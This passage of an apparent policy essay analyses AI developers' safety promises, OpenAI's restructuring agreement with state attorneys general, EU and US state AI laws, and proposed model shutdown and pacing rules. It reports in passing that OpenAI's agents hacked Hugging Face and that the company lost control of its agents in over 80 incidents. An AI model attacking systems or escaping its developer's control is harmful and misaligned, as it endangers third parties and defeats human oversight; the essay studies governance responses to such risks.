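A better defence of conditional promises comes from the safety agreement in Han and colleagues' model. A rival benefits from staying out when a developer promises safety unconditionally, but making the promise conditional can give the rival a reason to join. This works only if rivals want Anthropic to wait so much that they will become safer themselves, and if they trust Anthropic to judge whether they have. Anthropic's policy also lacks the agreement with rivals and the penalty for cheating that the model includes.

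### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four levels of risk. The company would release a model only if safeguards reduced its risk to "medium" or lower, and would keep developing it only if they reduced the risk to "high" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI cut the levels to two. A model with High capability now needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development as well. The Decoder reports that management decides whether the safeguards are good enough, with advice from an internal group.

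The revision also included an escape clause. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

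The argument for letting OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker is that strict safeguards achieve little once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop only 50 percent. OpenAI could drop to 60 percent and still be more protective. If other companies reasoned the same way, the least careful one would lower everyone's standards. The requirement not to increase overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that requirement. Anthropic had rejected this reasoning in its 2023 footnote, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic too may justify going ahead partly by citing the risks other developers create, although its board and the Trust must then approve.

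OpenAI's clause is narrower in that it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, a release that outsiders can often observe. Anthropic's promise to delay can lapse because the company believes a rival is catching up.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI had promised in its 2025 framework to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stricter controls, Reuters reported. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model and said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios. Two days later it began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests.

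The condition may therefore have had an effect, since OpenAI held back abilities that some customers would have paid for. But less than four weeks passed between the warning and the release, and OpenAI decided for itself which safeguards were adequate. Its agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave it another reason for caution. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI would have done under a weaker framework, so they cannot tell how much of the restraint came from the promise.

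### How companies scored on earlier promises

Researchers have more evidence on promises that companies made to governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' public disclosures against eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

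A company with excellent but secret security would also score zero, so these results measure openness as well as conduct. The White House commitments covered testing, security and sharing information, but none required a company to stop, so even a perfect score would not show that a company would hold back a profitable model.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

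Some of the criteria may suit nuclear plants better than AI companies, and a company with a poor written policy may still act responsibly. But the researchers found that almost no company had specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, and without that threshold a company can hardly break a promise to pause.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, NDTV Profit reported.

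Audits could fill a gap in the earlier studies, which relied mostly on what companies chose to publish. An auditor with access to internal records might discover that a company had skipped a test or ignored the result. The auditor could tell the board, and perhaps the public, but could not stop the company from going ahead with the model. If the company had rewritten its policy first, the auditor might find no breach to report.

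### What could make a company keep its word

A company's reputation gives it some reason to keep its promises, but Anthropic's experience suggests that customers do not severely punish a company for breaking one. Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026, and its revenue kept growing rapidly. Few customers may have noticed, and many would lose out if Anthropic held back a better model. A large customer could bind Anthropic more firmly by writing a safety condition into its contract, because Anthropic could not change the condition alone. In 2023 Anthropic planned to put similar conditions in its contracts with the companies that distribute its models.

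Staff know more than customers and are harder to replace. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei responded with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Anthropic's policy lets employees report breaches anonymously and protects their right to raise safety concerns in public. But since July, the company has been required to show unredacted Risk Reports to only 200 employees, under 4 percent of its staff. Others with regular clearance see a lightly redacted version.

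Anthropic's 5,300 employees also hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The average is about $44 million each, though the founders and early staff surely hold far more than most. If a delay cut the share price by 10 percent, employees would together lose $23 billion. The seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can also dissolve the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to defeat the Trust in a dispute over delaying a model.

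Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public good. That duty helps them defend an expensive delay but does not require one.

Securities law forbids listed companies from misleading investors about important facts. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei said it would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. If the company were secretly ignoring its own safety tests when it made such a statement, investors might sue once the truth came out and the shares fell. They would have a much weaker case if Anthropic had meant the promise and later changed it openly. And if breaking the promise raised the share price, investors would have no loss to recover, even if it put everyone else in danger.

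California's transparency law comes closer to enforcing the promise itself. It requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes it harder for a developer to quietly ignore a promise, but also gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin considers weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy. He says it contains no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses only inside the company, where much of the risk from automated AI research would arise.

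## OpenAI's restructuring: conditions attached to something the developer needed

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, but it needs a state's consent to change an agreement with that state. In October 2025 OpenAI accepted safety conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California so that they would not oppose its restructuring. Like a government completing the IMF's prior actions, it had to accept the conditions before it got what it needed.

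### Why two states had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm, but Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett says in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that its nonprofit status made it hard to raise capital and pay employees in shares. In 2024 news emerged that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit public benefit corporation.

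Charity law gave both states a reason to intervene. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. Either could have opposed the restructuring in court. OpenAI might have won, but its investors would have had to wait for the result.

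A long delay in restructuring would have been expensive for OpenAI. In spring 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Fortune (2025) called Delaware's decision not to object a "critical regulatory hurdle".

### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, gives the fullest statement of the terms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the new company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. These rights last only while the foundation holds a special class of shares, and the foundation's board decides whether to give them up.

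The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

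OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares or a move out of California. An incomplete notice does not count. The attorney general can hire experts to review these changes at the foundation's expense, and senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter. The 21 days give him time to go to court, but the agreement gives him no express veto.

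| Condition | Who can check it | Who can enforce it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation controls the company | The public, from corporate filings; the attorney general, from notices | The foundation; the attorney general | New directors, or a court order restoring the foundation's rights |
| Committee can halt a release | The committee; the attorney general, who receives the contract granting the power | The committee; the attorney general, if OpenAI removes the power | An order to halt, or a court order restoring the power |
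| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The foundation and the committee's chair | The foundation; the attorney general, if he can prove what the directors considered | New directors, or a court order |
| Notice and meetings | The attorney general | The attorney general | A court order to provide them |

The last column is partly an inference, because the agreement sends disputes to a San Francisco court but does not list remedies, set a fine or require a bond. But the agreement can end only with both sides' written consent, so OpenAI cannot drop a condition on its own, the way Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

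Delaware announced similar terms, including advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

### A power to halt, but no duty to use it

The agreement allows the committee to halt a release but names no event, such as a failed test, that would require it to. Outsiders therefore have no trigger to look for, and a committee that let a dangerous model through would not obviously have broken the agreement.

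The duty to consider only the mission looks more promising for a developer in financial trouble. In the compliance inequality, the owners decide whether to break a condition by comparing what the company will be worth to them if they keep it and if they break it. Directors who follow the duty ignore that value. But a director may sincerely believe that humanity will be worse off if OpenAI fails and a careless rival takes its place. He can then treat the company's survival as part of the mission, and it would be hard to prove him wrong in court.

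The foundation also has money at stake. It owns 26 percent of the company, a share CalMatters valued at $130 billion. If halting a release cut the company's value by 10 percent, the foundation would have $13 billion less for its charitable work.

There is no public record of the committee using its power to halt a release. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI presented the decision as its own. The committee may have pressed for it in private, staff may have expected the committee to object, or the committee may have played no part.

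Control over releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the models involved were still being tested, and the main one was an internal research model. The committee also oversees safety during development, so it could have demanded better isolation or monitoring, but the public does not know whether it did.

### Leverage before and after approval

If a regulator is strongest just before it grants what a developer needs, OpenAI should have conceded more before October 2025 than afterwards. It conceded a great deal before then. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, after what the Delaware Department of Justice calls "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, the attorneys general told OpenAI's board that September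 that the revised plan was still "subject to review" and urged it to "amplify safety".

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had criticized the restructuring, counted 20 concessions in the final agreements. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original plan. The attorneys general may not have won these concessions alone. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned California's attorney general to act, and OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions".

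After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, the attorneys general had no approval to withhold. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena soon afterwards (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had served its own. Two weeks later, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

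California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). It also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators of more than 80 (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Attorney General Rob Bonta's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*), and no court has tested either side's claims.

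If the complaint is right, the approval changed who gains from delay. Bonta's 2025 promise not to object depended on OpenAI's information being complete, so OpenAI could have lost the deal by withholding any. In 2026, withholding information slowed the state's investigation while OpenAI stayed in business. Makena's makers had benefited similarly from the FDA's slow withdrawal procedure.

The comparison has a weakness because the states' demands changed between the two years. In 2025 they mostly asked OpenAI to keep or create formal powers, which restrict the company little until someone uses them. In 2026 California wanted internal records that could help it win a lawsuit, and changes to how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI might have resisted those demands before the restructuring too.

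### What the lawsuit can do

California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta could have made both claims against a developer that had never signed an agreement with him. The agreement may still have helped his office follow events through its regular meetings. He said the office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report.

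California is suing both the company and the foundation that the agreement relies on to keep the company safe.

California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, far too little to influence OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, they would owe $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

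A court order could matter more than either. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring and other safeguards, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could end the case before the public learned much. The attorneys general kept some of their power when they let the restructuring go ahead, but they lost a quick way to use it.

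California also has a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The 2025 agreement praises the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings. Bonta sued anyway, but he has not yet had to decide whether to accept a weak settlement.

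### The planned flotation

In early June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). The agreement requires OpenAI to notify California that it is going public only if doing so involves one of the four changes listed above, so the states did not automatically get a second chance to bargain.

They can still make a flotation harder, because investors may pay less for a company that a court could order to change how it works. The 42 attorneys general served their subpoena within two weeks of the filing. The subpoena concerned matters such as advertising and the treatment of children, not the agreement, and there is no evidence that the attorneys general timed it to affect the flotation. In May, critics had asked Bonta to check before the flotation whether the agreement gave the foundation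 enough independence. One of them, Teri Olle of Economic Security Project's California branch, warned that the unresolved questions were a potential liability for OpenAI's investors.

A successful flotation would weaken this leverage again. It would give OpenAI more cash to survive a halt, but it would also add shareholders who would lose money from one. The agreement requires directors to ignore those losses when they decide safety questions, and a flotation could make that duty harder to keep.

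No public record shows that either state has amended its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI also has reason to defend the agreements, because they protect the restructuring from the states' objections. In April 2026 it warned both attorneys general that a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival, could undermine them, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*. If Bonta tried to reopen the restructuring itself, OpenAI could point to his promise not to object. He would probably have to show that OpenAI had given him false or incomplete information, or rely on the other legal rights he reserved.

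### Could the states have got more?

The consumer group Public Citizen wanted the attorneys general to reject the plan. It argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, despite the nonprofit's formal control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the group's co-president, Robert Weissman, later called that control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

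*OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published a year after the agreement, objects that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. California had required the foundation to have one more director, besides the committee's chair, who served only the foundation. OpenAI met this condition about seven weeks before the deadline by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. But the same people hold a majority on both boards, so the foundation is unlikely to remove the company's directors.

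The scorecard also says that the agreement requires the foundation to give its safety committee enough staff and resources, and that the foundation probably hasn't done so. The agreement's wording is weaker. The company must supply the staff and services that the foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. A board that asked for little help would not break this condition.

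The case for the deal is that the states might have got less by fighting. Suppose Bonta valued keeping the old structure at 100, the agreement at 60 and OpenAI's original plan at 0. If losing in court meant getting the original plan, fighting made sense only with more than a 60 percent chance of winning. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, described "a long and intensive negotiation", and Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. Bartlett expected the safety committee to have a "pretty active role".

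This argument is fairly convincing against critics who wanted the states to block the restructuring altogether, but less convincing as a defence of every term. Requiring OpenAI to tell both attorneys general whenever it lost control of an agent would probably have been a small burden on the company in 2025. California might then have learned of the 80 incidents without a subpoena.

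## AI laws in force and the proposed power to block a model

California got its agreement with OpenAI because the company needed the state to allow its restructuring. Most developers need no such permission, so a government that wants to bind all of them has to pass a law. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, which rely mainly on disclosure and fines. In autumn 2026, several people proposed stronger rules that could stop or delay a model.

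### What the existing laws require

The EU's AI Act carries the largest fines. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

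Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks these rules deliberately or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.

California's transparency law, SB 53, leaves large developers to write most of their own conditions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that companies design the precautions and publish their evidence because they hold much of the expertise, while the state checks their claims. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

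Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). But the law covers only incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Developers might not have to report a cyberattack that injured nobody, like the one on Hugging Face. This may help explain why California sued OpenAI under older laws.

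New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 set those limits at $10 million and $30 million, and banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state has since cut the fines and dropped the ban.

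Illinois's SB 315 follows the same approach and adds an annual independent compliance audit starting in 2028, according to Tam. An audit raises *p*, the chance of punishment in the compliance inequality, because it makes the state more likely to learn of a breach.

Amodei has said that Anthropic supported all three state laws because disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write more precise rules. He said rules written too early might miss the real dangers.

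### How much the fines would hurt

Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of revenue. For a fast-growing company, the largest possible fine equals far fewer days of current revenue, because the Commission bases it on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the roughly $1.2 billion it took in a year earlier. If its revenue in the second half of 2025 was three times that of the first, the year's total was about $4.7 billion and the largest possible fine in 2026 is about $140 million, an amount Anthropic took in every 18 hours in the third quarter.

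The guess about late 2025 hardly affects the conclusion. Even if revenue in the second half had been seven times that in the first, the fine would equal only a day and a half of current revenue.

The maximum fine will rise sharply in January 2027 if "previous year" means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition cases. The table is based on that interpretation and on the assumption that Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the third quarter's.

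| Maximum penalty | Amount for Anthropic | Time to take in that much at the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| EU, decision in 2026 | about $140 million | 18 hours |
| EU, decision in 2027 | about $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |

A six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion and a six-month delay about $14.5 billion, according to the earlier estimates. A fine of $140 million would not make either delay worthwhile, even if Anthropic were certain to pay it. The 2027 fine, if certain, would roughly equal the cost of the six-week delay. If the chance of punishment were 50 percent, the expected fine would equal the cost of only about three weeks' delay.

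The compliance inequality gives a similar result for other companies. If a developer is worth ten times its yearly turnover, a fine of 3 percent of turnover takes 0.3 percent of its value. In the earlier example, the expected fine needed to make the healthy developer comply was 5.3 percent of its value, and for the desperate one it was 75 percent. But the €15 million minimum could hurt a small company badly. A start-up with sales of $40 million would owe more than a third of a year's revenue.

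The state fines may be large enough to make companies comply with much of what the state laws require, since publishing a framework is cheap and a company gains little by refusing. The fines are too small to matter when a company has promised an expensive delay in its framework, because breaking that promise in California would cost at most $1 million per violation.

### Taking a model off the market

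Restricting a model's sale takes away what the developer hoped to gain by releasing it. The desperate developer has an 80 percent chance of surviving if it releases its model and a 20 percent chance if it does not. If a regulator blocked the release everywhere at once, the developer's chance would stay at 20 percent whether or not it tried to release the model.

The Commission can restrict only the European market. If a quarter of the developer's gain from the release would come from Europe, losing that market lowers the 80 percent to 65. The expected fine needed for compliance then falls from 75 to 69, which is still far more than the AI Act allows. The developer can also keep using the model internally.

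A restriction under the Act is formally a request, and a developer that refuses it faces another fine of up to 3 percent. Refusing would probably cost the developer more than the fine, because European banks and hospitals would hesitate to buy a model that the Commission had asked the developer to withdraw.

### Europe's postponement of its high-risk rules

The AI Act also imposes duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amending law entered into force on 27 July and moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the EU moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

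The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, saying that the technical standards companies needed were late and that many member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. It argued that going ahead without them would make compliance more expensive and uncertain. These grounds are reasonable, and they concern the regulators' lack of preparation as much as the companies'.

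But the postponement rewarded companies that had not prepared. Suppose a company can spend €10 million to be ready on time, or do nothing and lose €15 million if the deadline holds. It would expect preparing to be cheaper only if it thought the chance of a postponement was below one in three. After one postponement, more companies may put the chance of another above one in three.

The Commission had asked for the duties to start once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with the new dates as a final limit. The amending law fixed the dates instead, which leaves the Commission less discretion. The EU let enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models begin on schedule, so the delay is only indirect evidence of how firmly it will treat frontier developers.

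### Four proposals from autumn 2026

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has changed his position on blocking models. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have made the largest developers build a "kill switch" for their models. In September 2026, after the AI cyberattacks, he signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which asked state agencies to recommend how the law could require a kill switch. The agencies published their report in November, with advice from four outside experts.

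According to Random Lengths News, the report recommends that the state set baseline standards, order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to build its successors. Anthropic's draft federal bill, Amodei's waiting period and a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offer other ways to stop or slow a model.

| Proposal | Who can stop or delay a model | How quickly | On what evidence | Which rivals it binds |
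|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's emergency shutdown | State officials | At once, with court review afterwards | An imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control | Large developers within the state's reach |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Department of Commerce asks | After the judge rules | A near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The largest developers in the United States |
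| Amodei's waiting period | The law, for 60 to 90 days; an agency could extend it | Automatically | A developer has finished training a new frontier model | All frontier developers under US law |
| Pachocki's limits | Each developer | When a model reaches the limit | The model's perplexity score and other measurements | Only those that agree |

#### California's emergency shutdown

California would use its shutdown power if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order.

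A regulator can threaten a temporary shutdown more convincingly than it can threaten to close a company. In the earlier example, the regulator did nothing because the public would lose 40 if the developer closed, but only 25 if the breach were tolerated. If the public would lose only 5 from a two-week shutdown, the regulator would order it. But a developer with four months of cash might not survive a much longer shutdown, and the regulator would then face the original problem.

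UA.News reports that officials would need "compelling evidence" of the threat. This standard protects developers from careless officials but may be too strict for an emergency. Suppose a two-week shutdown would cost a developer and its customers $0.8 billion if the alarm proved false, and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the alarm were real. The shutdown would be worthwhile on average if the chance of a real threat were above about 7 percent. Officials who waited until they were fairly sure would often act too late.

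Better evidence would reduce both kinds of mistake. The report recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. It also recommends that the state license the auditors who test models and consider assigning them to developers, so that companies do not choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR said at a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they assess, CalMatters reports.

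But the new system will not be ready soon. Newsom's order gives the state until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for approving independent verifiers. The shutdown power needs a new law, which legislators could propose from 7 December 2026. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, supports giving the state "real shutdown authority".

#### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer. Baker Botts reports that the evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill covers. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

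The judge protects the developer from a hasty or political decision, but the model may stay in use while the two sides argue. If a new model raised Anthropic's revenue by 30 percent, as in the earlier example, each week of argument would be worth about $390 million in revenue. The bill would be stronger if the department could suspend a model for a few days while the judge considered the case.

The threshold of $1 billion or 50 people is also very high. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused damage or deaths on that scale. The bill covers foreseeable harm, so the department would not have to wait for a disaster. But it would have to persuade a judge that a disaster was likely enough and soon enough, perhaps with evidence from tests that experts disagree about. A model that had only failed a required test might stay on sale.

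#### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's waiting period begins whenever a developer finishes training a frontier model, whether or not anyone predicts a disaster. For 60 to 90 days, the developer may not use that model to help build a more capable one. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version on itself that exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A developer could still sell the new model while it waited, so the rule would cost a company that was short of cash much less than a ban on release. If the new model made research 30 percent faster than the old one did, a developer that waited 90 days would lose the equivalent of 27 days of research at the old speed. With Anthropic's 14 days, it would lose about four. Of the four proposals, this one would be the easiest for a desperate developer to comply with.

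But outsiders would find the rule hard to check, because the forbidden work happens inside the company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work under its 14-day rule. An engineer who uses the new model to fix a training program might help with both safety and capability. A regulator would need records of which models the company's researchers had used, and for what.

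*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines the waiting period with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a broader power to pace development. That power would let a regulator block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports much of this but worries that companies could meet the reporting and testing requirements on paper without becoming safer.

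#### Pachocki's limits on perplexity

Developers define their danger thresholds so differently that outsiders struggle to tell when a model has crossed one, according to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Pachocki proposed a common measure on 22 November. It is called perplexity, and it shows how well a model predicts the next token, or small piece of text, in material it has not seen before. Researchers usually report its logarithm:

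log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(correct token),

where N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model gave to each correct one. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and stay within it until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

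A developer can measure perplexity during training, so it could stop before promising customers a release date, which should make compliance easier. But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps, greatly improves performance without changing the score, as Pachocki acknowledges in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would hardly have slowed OpenAI during those years.

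Companies also train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. A common test set would help, but a company close to the limit would have reason to argue over which one to use.

Pachocki's proposal does not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also has not specified exactly what would allow developers to pass the limit, or who would verify their claims, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Without a penalty, the developer with the most to gain from passing the limit could leave the agreement freely.

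### Officials who block models without published rules

The US government already blocked a leading model in June 2026, when it revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model, because of security fears. The order used export-control law and lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Anthropic's revenue still rose by almost half from the second quarter to the third, so a short block need not ruin a large developer.

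The episode also shows how officials could misuse a blocking power. Dean Ball, a former White House official who now works at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the government had in effect created a licensing system without knowing what it required. OpenAI has an interest in the question because it was under similar pressure to limit a model's release, but De Mooy also criticizes the lack of published criteria.

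Unpredictable blocking is unfair, and it also weakens the incentive to comply. Suppose officials would block 60 percent of models with poor safeguards and 50 percent of models with good ones. Building good safeguards would then reduce a developer's risk of being blocked by only 10 percentage points. A developer short of money might reasonably spend it on lobbying instead.

De Mooy suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests secret. Export controls on encryption and computer chips have long worked this way. Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval and bar federal agencies other than Commerce from suspending a model, so it would seem to rule out a repeat of June's order. This safeguard is useful, but it also protects Anthropic from the kind of action the government had taken against it five months earlier.

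### Rules written by the companies they bind

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei would give officials great power without explaining how to control them. He also expects the leading developers to write the rules and use them to keep others out, Freedom Bunker reports.

The proposals give limited support to his second fear. Anthropic's framework, on which its draft bill builds, covers only developers that train very large models, according to Baker Botts. They must also have AI revenue above $500 million a year or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, so a small start-up would be exempt. The draft's leniency towards Anthropic itself is more suspicious, because it makes blocking a model difficult and would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Later in November, Amodei wrote that a federal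 law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The final bill will show which position Anthropic supports where the two conflict.

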